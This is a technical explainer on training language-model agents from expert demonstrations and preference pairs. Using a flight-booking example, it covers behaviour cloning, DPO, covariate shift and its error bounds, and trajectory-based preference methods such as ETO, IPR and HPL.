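# Training AI Agents on Expert Demonstrations and Preferences, and the Limits of Their Coverage

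## What demonstrations and preferences teach an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, clicks a button or types some text, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Pre-training on large amounts of text gives a model broad knowledge but little practice at such tasks, so developers usually train it further on examples of the work. One common kind is the demonstration, a record of an expert carrying out a task, which the model learns to reproduce. Another is the preference pair, two pieces of behaviour with a label marking the better one.

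*A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data from experts and human-defined rules as high quality but "limited in scalability and coverage". Scalability is mostly a matter of cost. Coverage is how well the data represents the situations and choices that matter once the agent is in use. According to the survey, expert records may miss the varied or unexplored situations of a complex environment. Any finite set of records misses something, but how much the gaps hurt the agent's performance is much less clear, because models generalise beyond their examples. The effect depends on exactly what the model learns from a demonstration or preference pair during training.

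### A flight booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest round trip from Kathmandu to Shanghai, leaving on 2 May and returning on 5 May. This task comes from a demonstration in *CogAgent* (2023), which introduced a vision-language model for operating screens, but it leaves out the original's hotel booking. A simplified demonstration might run as follows.

| Step | What the page shows | The expert's action |
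|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty search form | Type "Kathmandu" as the departure city |
| 2 | The form with a departure city | Type "Shanghai" as the destination |
| 3 | A calendar | Click 2 May |
| 4 | The calendar with one date chosen | Click 5 May |
| 5 | The completed form | Click "Search" |
| 6 | A list of flights in "Recommended" order | Click "Recommended" to open the sorting menu |
| 7 | The sorting menu | Click "Lowest price" |
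| 8 | The list with the cheapest flight on top | Click "Choose" beside the first flight |

The state at any step is all the information the agent has when it chooses an action, not just the page. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a method for training on expert records, the state includes the system instruction, the conversation so far, the available tools and all earlier observations. At step 6, the state therefore contains the user's request and the five actions already taken. The page itself often reaches the model as text. *Weasel* (2026), for example, flattens it into a list of elements, each with an identifier, and the agent clicks an element by giving its identifier.

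A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt, and a demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produced. A policy, here the language model, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Choosing well from a real page is harder than in the table. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired crowd workers to demonstrate tasks on 137 real websites and kept 2,350 demonstrations, which averaged about seven actions each on pages with more than a thousand elements.

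### Learning by copying

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to reproduce given outputs. Applied to demonstrations it is the same thing as behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations, and $\tau$ for one trajectory of $T$ steps. At step $t$ the expert faced state $s_t$ and took action $a_t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model assigns to that action. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the demonstrations. The logarithm heavily penalizes assigning a low probability to the expert's action. An action assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds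 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss.

An action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so in practice the sum runs over tokens. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, mask the tokens from the environment so that the model learns to act on a web page rather than predict its contents. Their demonstrations also include a short written rationale before each action, and the model learns to copy both.

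The loss has a term for each state in the demonstrations and no other terms. Minimizing it raises the probability of the one action the expert took in each of those states. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of "open the sorting menu" at step 6 lowers the combined probability of the alternatives by the same amount, whether they were disastrous or just as good.

### Learning by comparing

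A preference pair records one of those alternatives alongside the preferred action. At step 6, with the flights in "Recommended" order, the preferred action is to open the sorting menu. The rejected action, a tempting mistake, is to click "Choose" beside the top flight, which may not be the cheapest. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) uses web data of this form, pairing the expert's preferred action with a contrasting, rejected one and a written rationale for the preference. Other pairs compare whole trajectories.

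To turn comparisons into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every action $a$ in state $s$ has a hidden reward $r(s,a)$, a number for how good it is, and that the chance of a judge preferring $A$ to $B$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,A) - r(s,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

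The older way to use this model has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores behaviour as the judge would, and then apply reinforcement learning to make the agent's scores rise. A penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy, the frozen model from which training started. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

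$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(s)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$. Computing $Z(s)$ would be very expensive, but it is the same for both actions in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model yields a loss on the policy alone:

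$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+,a^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of pairs, each with a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$. Each fraction is an action's current probability divided by its probability before training. Both fractions therefore start at one, and the loss on every pair starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use in *Human or Synthetic?*, and training has doubled the probability of opening the menu and halved that of choosing the top flight. The loss on that pair falls only to about 0.63, so training keeps raising the first probability relative to the second. This effect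 is strongest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. As with SFT, a state that appears in no pair has no term in the loss.

### From comparing clips to comparing with experts

Researchers developed preference learning for tasks that people could neither demonstrate nor reduce to a formula. Work on learning from human ratings and rankings goes back at least to 2011, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. One such task is controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, where nobody can show the robot how to move but anyone can say which of two movements looks better. People compared one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot's movements, and about an hour of this feedback taught it to do a backflip. For language, Rafailov and colleagues make the weaker claim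 that judging two of a model's answers is often easier than writing an expert one.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations to the preference comparisons and assumed that the human trajectory is always better than the agent's, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) recounts. Pairs built around an expert's actions rely on much the same assumption, so a technique for tasks without demonstrations now, oddly, depends on them.

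### The expert is often a model

The expert can be a model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reviews agent training and describes the dominant pattern as a student model imitating the actions of a strong teacher model. Model demonstrations are attractive because they cost less than human ones. *Explorer* (2025) reports a cost of 28 cents for each successful web trajectory from a model, which would put its set of 94,000 at roughly 26,000 dollars. *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates that the human labour behind several hand-built agent datasets cost between 4 and 425 dollars per task, a range that reflects both differences between the datasets and an assumed wage of 2 to 25 dollars an hour.

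Cheap preference data can lack variety. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human preference pair at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic chat pair at about one cent. The synthetic pairs were far better value on a small budget, but their benefit levelled off within a few hundred dollars. They suggest this was probably because one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so each further batch added less that was new. Their tasks were chat and summarization, and a stronger generator might have produced further gains. Even so, a teacher model that books a thousand flights without a mistake, like a person who does the same, never shows an agent how to recover from one.

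A more capable teacher model does not always produce better training data. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared teachers on a common set of command-line tasks, using 8,100 successful trajectories from each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but produced the weakest students, while the strongest students came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved the fewest. Since all the trajectories were successful, their correctness does not explain the difference. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found a similar reversal with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the strongest model in its comparison but the worst teacher.

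### Coverage of tasks, states and actions

"Coverage" can refer to several gaps, and a dataset may be good on one and poor on another.

Task coverage is the range of jobs in the data. Demonstrations of flight bookings may or may not help an agent fill in a visa form. Deng and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with new tasks on familiar websites, new websites in familiar domains, and whole domains left out of the training data.

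State coverage concerns the situations that can arise within one job. The expert in the table never picks the wrong month, never meets an expired session and never finds the cheapest fare sold out. Careful editing can narrow coverage further. When Deng and colleagues cleaned their recordings, they removed superfluous steps, including clicks that closed pop-up windows. This was reasonable, but it also removed evidence of how to deal with a pop-up. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares such training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice will rarely reach. An agent that makes an early mistake can end up in a situation far from anything in its data and make another.

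Action coverage concerns the choices available in a single state. At step 6 the expert opened the sorting menu, but a price filter might have worked as well. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) trains a model to score the steps of web agents. To find rejected actions, it sampled five candidates from various models at each expert state and kept those that differed from the expert's action. Some of these were valid, such as typing a product name straight into a search box that the expert had clicked first. *Web-Shepherd* uses rules to minimise such cases. When the rules miss one, the preference pair teaches the agent to avoid a good action, which is worse than teaching it nothing.

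An agent may handle situations missing from the dataset because of what it learned in pre-training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pre-trained model already places on high-quality responses. A model pre-trained on thousands of pages about booking sites may handle a sold-out fare even if no demonstration contains one. Counting what a dataset omits is therefore only a start, and tests are needed to show whether the omissions harm the agent's performance.

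### Who generates the states, and who judges the actions

For any method of training an agent, we can ask who generates the states and who judges the actions taken in them. Data is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy otherwise.

| Training data | Who generates the states | Who judges the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The expert | The expert, by acting |
| Pairs of expert and contrasting actions | The expert | The expert's choice, by assumption |
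| Clips of the agent's behaviour (Christiano and colleagues) | The agent | A person |
| The agent's attempts, graded token by token (Thinking Machines) | The agent | A stronger model |
| The agent's attempts, with a score at the end | The agent | A test or the environment |

The DPO loss accepts preference pairs from any source, but the source affects the results. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from one model, used the DPO loss throughout and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training answers. When the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, the trained model won 53 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. When the current model wrote them during training, it won 83 percent. These were single replies to chat prompts, so the size of the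 gap may not carry over to web sessions, where each action also determines which page comes next.

Du and colleagues sort preference methods mainly by where the preferences come from. One group uses experts or human rules, and the other uses task scores or environment feedback. They criticise the first group for limited coverage, but their explanation concerns the situations that expert trajectories contain, not the source of the preferences. People can apply a rule to states that no expert ever visited, as long as the rule's author foresaw them. The method of Song and colleagues also has features of both groups. Du and colleagues place it under environment feedback, since the environment's reward decides which trajectory is preferred, but each pair compares an expert's trajectory with one of the agent's own. The agent's attempts add states that the expert never reached, but they add no new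 tasks, because the agent practises on the same instructions that the expert demonstrated.

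## How copying an expert leaves the agent unprepared for its own mistakes

Suppose an agent has learned to book flights by copying demonstrations like the one from Kathmandu to Shanghai. It types both cities correctly but clicks 2 June on the calendar instead of 2 May. No demonstration contains the resulting state. The most similar state in the training data is a calendar with 2 May selected, after which the expert clicked the 5th, so the agent clicks 5 June. It then searches, sorts by price and chooses the top flight. Each of these actions resembles the expert's, but the agent books the wrong trip because its mistake at step 3 spoiled six of the eight steps.

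Statisticians use the term covariate shift when a model in use receives inputs that differ from the ones it trained on. For an image classifier, the shift usually has an outside cause, such as a new camera. An agent causes the shift itself, because each action helps determine the next state. High accuracy on the expert's states is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do after an error.

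### How fast the damage can grow

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the worst-case loss from such errors grows with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps. Any action that differs from the expert's counts as an error, though some differences are harmless, as when the price filter would have worked as well as the sorting menu. Let $e_t$ be the agent's error rate at step $t$ in the states that the expert reaches, and $e$ its average over all steps. Each spoiled step adds 1 to the loss.

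Until its first error, the agent is in states that the expert could also have reached. Its chance of making that first error at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. In the worst case the error spoils step $t$ and every step after it, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Multiplying the chance by the damage and adding up over all steps gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

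In a 30-step task with a 2 percent error rate at every step, an agent has a $0.98^{30}$ chance of making no errors, or about 55 percent, if errors are independent. If an error spoils its own step and every later one, the expected number of spoiled steps is up to 0.02 × (30 + 29 + … + 1), or 9.3. That slightly overstates the worst case because it counts some steps more than once when the agent makes several errors; the exact figure for independent errors is about 7.7. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected number would be 0.02 × 30, or 0.6. Doubling the task to 60 steps doubles the 0.6 to 1.2 but raises the 9.3 to 36.6.

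The simpler formula $eT^2$ gives 18 for the 30-step task. An agent can reach that figure if it has a 60 percent error rate at the first step and none afterwards. Its error rate still averages 2 percent, and it loses an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that such problems exist, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions about the task or the training.

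A language-model agent will often do better than this, because pre-training may have taught it enough about calendars to notice that June is wrong and click back. The bound describes an agent that gets everything wrong after its first error, so it gives the maximum damage but is a poor estimate of the likely damage.

### Recoverable errors and feedback on the agent's own states

Ross and colleagues also proved a linear bound, which requires that the agent's error rate be $e$ in the states it reaches itself and that its errors be recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uTe$.

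In the proof, the agent acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving this handover one step later changes the result only if the agent's action at that step differs from the expert's. This happens with probability $e$ on average, and it makes the result worse by at most $u$. After $T$ such moves the agent is doing the whole task, and its result is on average at most $uTe$ worse than the expert's.

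With $u = 1$, the bound for the 30-step task is 0.6 steps, as before. If a wrong click can take five steps to undo, the bound rises to 3. If one error can ruin all 30 steps, the bound is 18 again, no better than without the feedback. In the flight example, a wrong month takes a few clicks to fix before payment, but afterward it may cost the price of the ticket.

The comparison between 9.3 and 0.6 slightly overstates the benefit of feedback. The first figure uses a 2 percent error rate in states the expert visits, while the second uses the same rate in states the agent reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. To get its error rate that low in those states, the agent needs training in them. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, provides this training by having the expert say what to do in each one.

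*Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy's 2026 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, works out when this sort of interaction is necessary and when it is enough. Swamy argues that it is necessary because recorded states cannot show whether an agent recovers from its mistakes. Suppose that two agents both match the expert on 98 percent of recorded steps, but after choosing the wrong month, one goes back and the other carries on. Any test on the expert's states would give them the same score. Swamy proves that methods which only match the expert on such states can produce an agent whose total penalty grows as $eT^2$. The proof uses a cliff, a problem in which one wrong action leads to a state with no way out.

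The cliff example also shows why interaction is not always enough. An agent that falls off can learn that it fell, but it cannot learn to recover, because no recovery is possible. Even if the agent can query an expert, an error rate of $e$ in a single state can still lead to a total loss on the order of $eT^2$. To keep the total loss linear in $T$, the agent would have to make errors less often as tasks got longer.

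Some interactive methods don't need an expert to answer questions. They let the agent make whole attempts and compare these with the demonstrations. But the agent may then have to search through a very large number of paths. For example, ten choices at each of eight steps make 100 million possible paths. Swamy's later algorithms shrink the search by starting attempts from states in the demonstrations.

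### When long tasks need not be harder to copy

For about a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain copying. Ross and Bagnell treat the agent's error rate as fixed and calculate how much worse it performs as a result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the argument is weaker than it looks. They study how many demonstrations the agent needs and find that, under certain conditions, this number does not depend on the length of the task.

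Their argument is easiest to follow for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Until the agent first departs from the expert, its run is one that the expert could have produced. The chance that the agent ever departs is therefore the same whether we follow the agent's own runs or check its choices along the expert's runs, so expert data is enough to estimate it. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and $R$, a departure can lose at most $R$, however badly the remaining steps go. In the worked example, the agent has a 45 percent chance of departing. Under a pass-or-fail score, where $R = 1$, its success rate can therefore be at most 45 percentage points below the expert's.

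Training with the logarithmic loss, the one used in supervised fine-tuning, pushes this chance down as demonstrations accumulate. With $n$ demonstrations and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 8R\cdot\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the trained agent's policy. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could express, and its logarithm measures how much there is to learn. Neural networks require a more general measure than a count. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound, which does not contain $T$.

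The two results are compatible because the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. If errors are independent, an agent with a 10 percent chance of making at least one error in 30 steps has an error rate of about 0.35 percent per step. To keep that chance at 10 percent over 60 steps, the rate must fall to about 0.18 percent. Under the conditions of the theorem, the same number of demonstrations gives the same guarantee at both lengths, though each demonstration of the 60-step task is twice as long.

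Those conditions are demanding, and language agents meet only some of them.

| Condition | Does it hold for language agents? |
|---|---|
| The model can represent the expert's policy | Doubtful for a small student of a strong teacher, or for a human expert who sees more than the model does |
| Training minimises the logarithmic loss | Yes, in supervised fine-tuning; approximate minimisation is enough |
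| The limit on total reward does not grow with the task's length | Yes for a pass-or-fail score, no for a reward at every step |
| The policy does not become harder to learn as tasks lengthen | Partly: a transformer uses the same parameters at every step, but longer tasks may call for a more complex policy |
| The demonstrations are independent samples of the expert's runs, from the same mix of tasks as the test | No for unseen tasks, and keeping only successful runs also skews the sample |
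| The expert is deterministic | Rarely: people vary, and teacher models usually sample their actions |

The last condition, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, matters least. Without it, a weaker guarantee still holds, and under a pass-or-fail score that guarantee still doesn't depend on the task's length. Halving the bound may then take four times as many demonstrations. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert questions during training does not remove this growth in the worst case.

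Their experiments illustrate the fourth condition. They gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so that it could represent the expert's policy, and scaled the rewards to keep the total fixed. Lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps made little difference for a simulated walking figure, and in the Atari game Beamrider the imitator did slightly better on longer runs. But when it had to close a string of brackets in the right order, it did worse as the strings grew. Longer strings require a more complex policy, whereas walking for longer requires only the same one. Filling in a long form is probably more like the walking task, while a software project in which each change depends on twenty earlier ones seems more like the bracket task.

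The biggest threat to the result for language agents is failure of the first condition, that the model can represent the expert. A follow-up paper, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025), drops this assumption. It gives training a weaker student on a powerful teacher as an example of where the assumption fails, and developers commonly train agents this way. Even when some available model would imitate whole trajectories well, the logarithmic loss can select a worse one, and the gap between them can grow in proportion to sequence length. For a language model, that length is measured in tokens, so a 30-step task with a written rationale at each step may be thousands of tokens long.

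Switching to corrections from the expert does not automatically solve this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those common in interactive imitation, faces the same barrier. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle, but requires too much computation to be practical. However, Foster and colleagues show that a mismatch between student and expert does little harm if it is small in a strict sense, which roughly means that the student never gives a very low probability to something the expert does. Whether student agents meet that standard has to be tested.

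Swamy's thesis mostly concerns models that cannot represent the expert, so Swamy sees no conflict with Foster and colleagues. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. Swamy cites Li and Zhang (2024), who count the expert's individual action labels and find that interaction saves effort, with larger savings on longer tasks. Counting labels seems fairer when a person corrects single clicks or a teacher model grades single tokens.

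Interaction sometimes adds little. In Swamy's experiments on two simulated robot tasks, plain copying matched the expert after 25 demonstrations, although on one task a method that also practised in the simulator did so with far less data. Swamy also compared two ways of training language models to write summaries from the same preference data. One used the recorded pairs directly. The other generated new summaries and used a reward model, trained on those pairs, to choose between them. The second was clearly better for ordinary summaries, but for two-word summaries its advantage was about one percentage point at most, and it vanished when the score was word overlap with a hidden reference text. Swamy's explanation is that generating new answers helps when judging an answer is simpler than producing one. Recovery from mistakes is unlikely to explain the gains, since a model writing a summary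 cannot delete a token. A browser agent can usually go back, so it has more to gain from practice than a summariser does.

### Why expert records contain so little recovery

A competent expert seldom makes the mistakes a learner must recover from, so expert demonstrations rarely show how to correct them. Demonstrations could in principle teach recovery if they contained enough of these mistakes, followed by corrections.

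Suppose an experienced travel agent picks the wrong month once in 1,000 bookings, and a newly trained language model does so once in 20. A thousand of the expert's demonstrations will contain about one example of correcting this mistake, but the model will need to correct it about 50 times in its next thousand bookings. The shortage of examples is worse if the expert is more careful or if an editor cuts detours from the recordings. This may partly explain why the strongest terminal agents have turned out to be poor teachers, although the comparisons between teachers do not isolate this effect.

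More demonstrations help in two ways, at very different rates. They make the agent depart from the expert's behavior less often, which is the effect Foster and colleagues measure, and if departures become rare enough, the agent hardly needs to recover. They also add examples of recovery, but only as often as the expert makes mistakes. An agent that still makes an error on 2 percent of its steps is far from able to do without these examples.

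Recovering from a mistake can also be easier to learn than the expert's way of avoiding it. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a poor first action is simple to correct in the second step. An agent that learns only from recorded demonstrations has to learn the complicated pattern, which can take arbitrarily many of them. An agent that can ask the expert about its own states needs only a few attempts, because it can give up on the first step and learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived, but some everyday tasks are a bit like it. An experienced researcher's choice of search terms is hard to imitate, but most people can try other words when the results are useless.

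Asking experts to make mistakes on purpose and then fix them would fill some of the gap in the demonstrations, but supervised fine-tuning would then teach the agent to make the mistake of clicking on June as well as to correct it by going back. Developers can leave the wrong click out of the loss and train only on the correction. However, they first have to find the wrong click, and the agent still gets no direct signal that clicking on June was worse than clicking on May.

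## How expert trajectories become preference pairs

A preference pair ranks the click on 2 May above the click on 2 June, which gives the agent a training signal that copying the expert does not. The better action comes from the expert's record, and most methods get the worse one by letting the agent act and using the action it takes.

The methods differ mainly in how much behaviour they compare at once. Song and colleagues compare whole trajectories in a method called ETO, short for exploration-based trajectory optimization. IPR, which Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares everything that follows a shared step. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, add comparisons of short groups of actions and call the result HPL, or hierarchical preference learning. *Agentic-DPO* compares single actions. If the agent clicks 2 June at step 3 of the flight booking,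 the four methods could produce these pairs:

| Method | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | All eight of the expert's actions | The agent's whole attempt, which books the wrong trip |
| IPR | The expert's actions from step 3 to the end | The agent's actions from step 3 to the end |
| HPL | The expert's two date clicks, 2 May and 5 May | The agent's two date clicks, 2 June and 5 June |
| *Agentic-DPO* | The click on 2 May | The click on 2 June |

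All four then train the agent on their pairs with a version of the DPO loss.

### Why the labels are usually right

The preferred trajectory in a pair is reliable when someone has checked that it works. For ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, Song and colleagues took expert trajectories from a search program that comes with the simulator. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, they used human records and those GPT-4 attempts that scored above 0.7 out of 1. GPT-4 averaged about 0.63 on WebShop in their tests, so its attempts needed this filter to be good enough to copy.

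The rejected side is useful because it comes from the learner, so it shows an error the agent is likely to make. Clicking the page footer at step 3 would also be wrong, but the agent was never likely to do that. In one WebShop task, the user wants a hair growth treatment "in the color 3pc" for less than 40 dollars. The agent trained only to copy experts found a suitable product but bought it without selecting the "3pcs" option, which earned half the reward. After training on preference pairs, the agent selected the option first. The demonstrations had taught it how to make a purchase but had not lowered the probability of buying too early.

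Some labels are still wrong because the agent may find a route as good as the expert's. ETO can catch these errors because the environment scores both trajectories. It discards the pair if the scores are equal and labels the agent's trajectory as preferred if it scored higher. *Agentic-DPO* never carries out the agent's action, so it has no score to check. It discards an action that matches the expert's tool and arguments, but a different action that would have worked as well stays in the data, labeled as a mistake.

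### Whole trajectories

ETO needs a set of expert trajectories and an environment that scores attempts. After supervised fine-tuning on the expert trajectories, the agent attempts each training task once. If its attempt and the expert's trajectory score differently, they form a preference pair. The agent trains on these pairs and can then repeat the cycle.

The DPO loss compares how much training has changed the probability of each trajectory. That probability depends on the environment's responses as well as the agent's choices, but the responses are equally likely under the trained policy and the reference policy, so they cancel. Writing $a_t^+, s_t^+$ for the actions and states of the preferred trajectory and $a_t^-, s_t^-$ for those of the rejected one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with

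$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)} \;-\; \sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}\right]$$

Steps that are identical in both trajectories cancel too. The expert and the agent both typed "Kathmandu" and "Shanghai", so the pair doesn't affect those actions, at least if the written rationales also match. The second sum includes everything the agent did from step 3 on. Opening the sorting menu was sensible even in the June booking, but the loss lowers its probability along with that of the wrong date. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the agent as wrong from the first action, because most environments do not reveal where an attempt went wrong.

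Even with this crude assignment of blame, ETO beat plain copying. The results date from 2024 and mostly use Llama-2-7B, a small model now several generations old, so the differences between methods matter more than the absolute scores. On ScienceWorld's unseen task variations, where an agent trained on boiling water might have to boil lead, the average score rose from 53.0 out of 100 with SFT to 65.0 with ETO. Adding the agent's own successful attempts to the SFT data gave only 54.3, which suggests that most of the gain came from the comparison with failures rather than extra practice. The share of tasks completed rose less, from 73.5 to 78.2 percent. ScienceWorld awards points for intermediate goals, so part of the score improvement was probably partial credit.

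Switching from water to lead is a fairly small step away from the training data. Repeating the cycle on the same tasks soon stopped helping. Scores on ScienceWorld and WebShop improved for two rounds and then began to fall. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent performed worse than it had with SFT alone. Song and colleagues think the agent overfits because each round compares new failures with the same set of expert trajectories.

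An experiment on WebShop also tested how much ETO depends on an expert. Instead of using demonstrations, it built pairs from the agent's own attempts and preferred the higher-scoring attempt in each pair.

| Training | Average score on WebShop |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Pairs of the agent's own attempts | 12.5 |
| SFT on the agent's own successes | 48.4 |
| SFT on the agent's own successes, then pairs | 51.2 |
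| SFT on expert trajectories | 63.1 |
| SFT on expert trajectories, then pairs with the expert (ETO) | 67.4 |

Training on preference pairs alone made the untrained agent worse. When both attempts in a pair are poor, the agent only learns to prefer one failure over another. After some form of imitation training, preference pairs added three or four points, whether or not an expert had been involved. Expert data contributed far more, since the best agent trained without it scored 16 points below ETO. Du and colleagues classify ETO under environment feedback, but most of its preferred trajectories, and much of its performance, come from experts.

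### Continuations and groups of actions

IPR narrows the comparison by leaving out the shared history. As Gao and colleagues describe it, at each step of an expert trajectory the method gives the agent everything that has happened so far, lets it choose the next action and finish the task, and compares this ending with the expert's. An agent that always fails at the calendar will never reach the sorting menu in its own attempts, but IPR also starts it from step 6, where it can make other mistakes and learn from them.

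The drawback is that IPR has to estimate how good each position is. It does this with rollouts, having the agent play on from the position several times and averaging the final scores. Gao and colleagues use five rollouts for each group of actions in HPL. If the agent's true chance of success from a position is 50 percent, the average of five pass-or-fail rollouts has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. That much noise can easily hide a modest difference between two actions.

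Some actions also have little value on their own. To get an apple from the fridge, the agent has to walk over, open the door and take the apple, and it gains nothing if it stops halfway. HPL therefore divides the expert's trajectory into groups of actions like these. From the start of each group, the agent generates the same number of actions, and the expert's group becomes the preferred side of the pair. Training combines these pairs with whole trajectories, IPR-style continuations and an SFT term that keeps the agent copying the expert. It begins with short groups in which the expert's actions led to much better results than the agent's, and later adds longer groups and pairs with closer results.

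Gao and colleagues compared the methods on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of database tasks, using expert trajectories from GPT-4o to train Qwen2.5-7B. SFT averaged 60.9, ETO 63.5, IPR 63.8 and HPL 67.3. On unseen ALFWorld scenarios, HPL reached 84.1 percent, compared with 73.6 for SFT and 78.1 for IPR.

The near tie between ETO and IPR suggests that finer comparisons alone do not help much. HPL's lead has several sources. Without the easy-to-hard ordering, it averaged 65.3, only 1.5 points above IPR. Its best version used GPT-4o to divide the trajectories into meaningful subtasks, but cutting them every three actions still gave 66.3. Removing the group comparisons lowered the score more than removing either of the other two kinds, so they do contribute.

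### Matching where the expert goes, and rating parts of the agent

The methods so far change which pieces of behaviour go into a pair, whereas direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO) changes the objective. Du and colleagues describe it as constraining the agent's state-action occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual DPO penalty measures how far the agent's choices drift from the reference policy's within given states. An occupancy constraint also accounts for which states those choices lead to. DMPO is therefore aimed at covariate shift, though it still relies on the expert's trajectories for examples of good behaviour.

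DMPO also corrects for length. The two sums in the loss have one term for each action, and failed attempts often contain extra actions. Suppose the expert needed eight actions and the agent took twelve. Lowering the log-probability of each rejected action by 0.1 changes the bracket by 1.2, while raising that of each preferred action by 0.1 changes it by only 0.8. Training can then reduce the loss faster by suppressing the failed attempt than by reinforcing the successful one. Dividing by length removes this imbalance.

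AMOR uses ratings of individual outputs instead of preference pairs. According to Du and colleagues, it first fine-tunes an agent made of separate modules, and people then give each module's output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A travel agency's reviewer might approve the output of the module that reads the user's dates and reject the output of the module that chooses the fare. AMOR then uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO, to raise the probability of approved outputs and lower that of rejected ones. Reviewers don't have to know how to do the task better, and their ratings identify which part of a long attempt failed, so it doesn't have to be inferred. However, a person has to make every rating, whereas the other methods get their rejected examples from a machine.

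### Single actions at the expert's states

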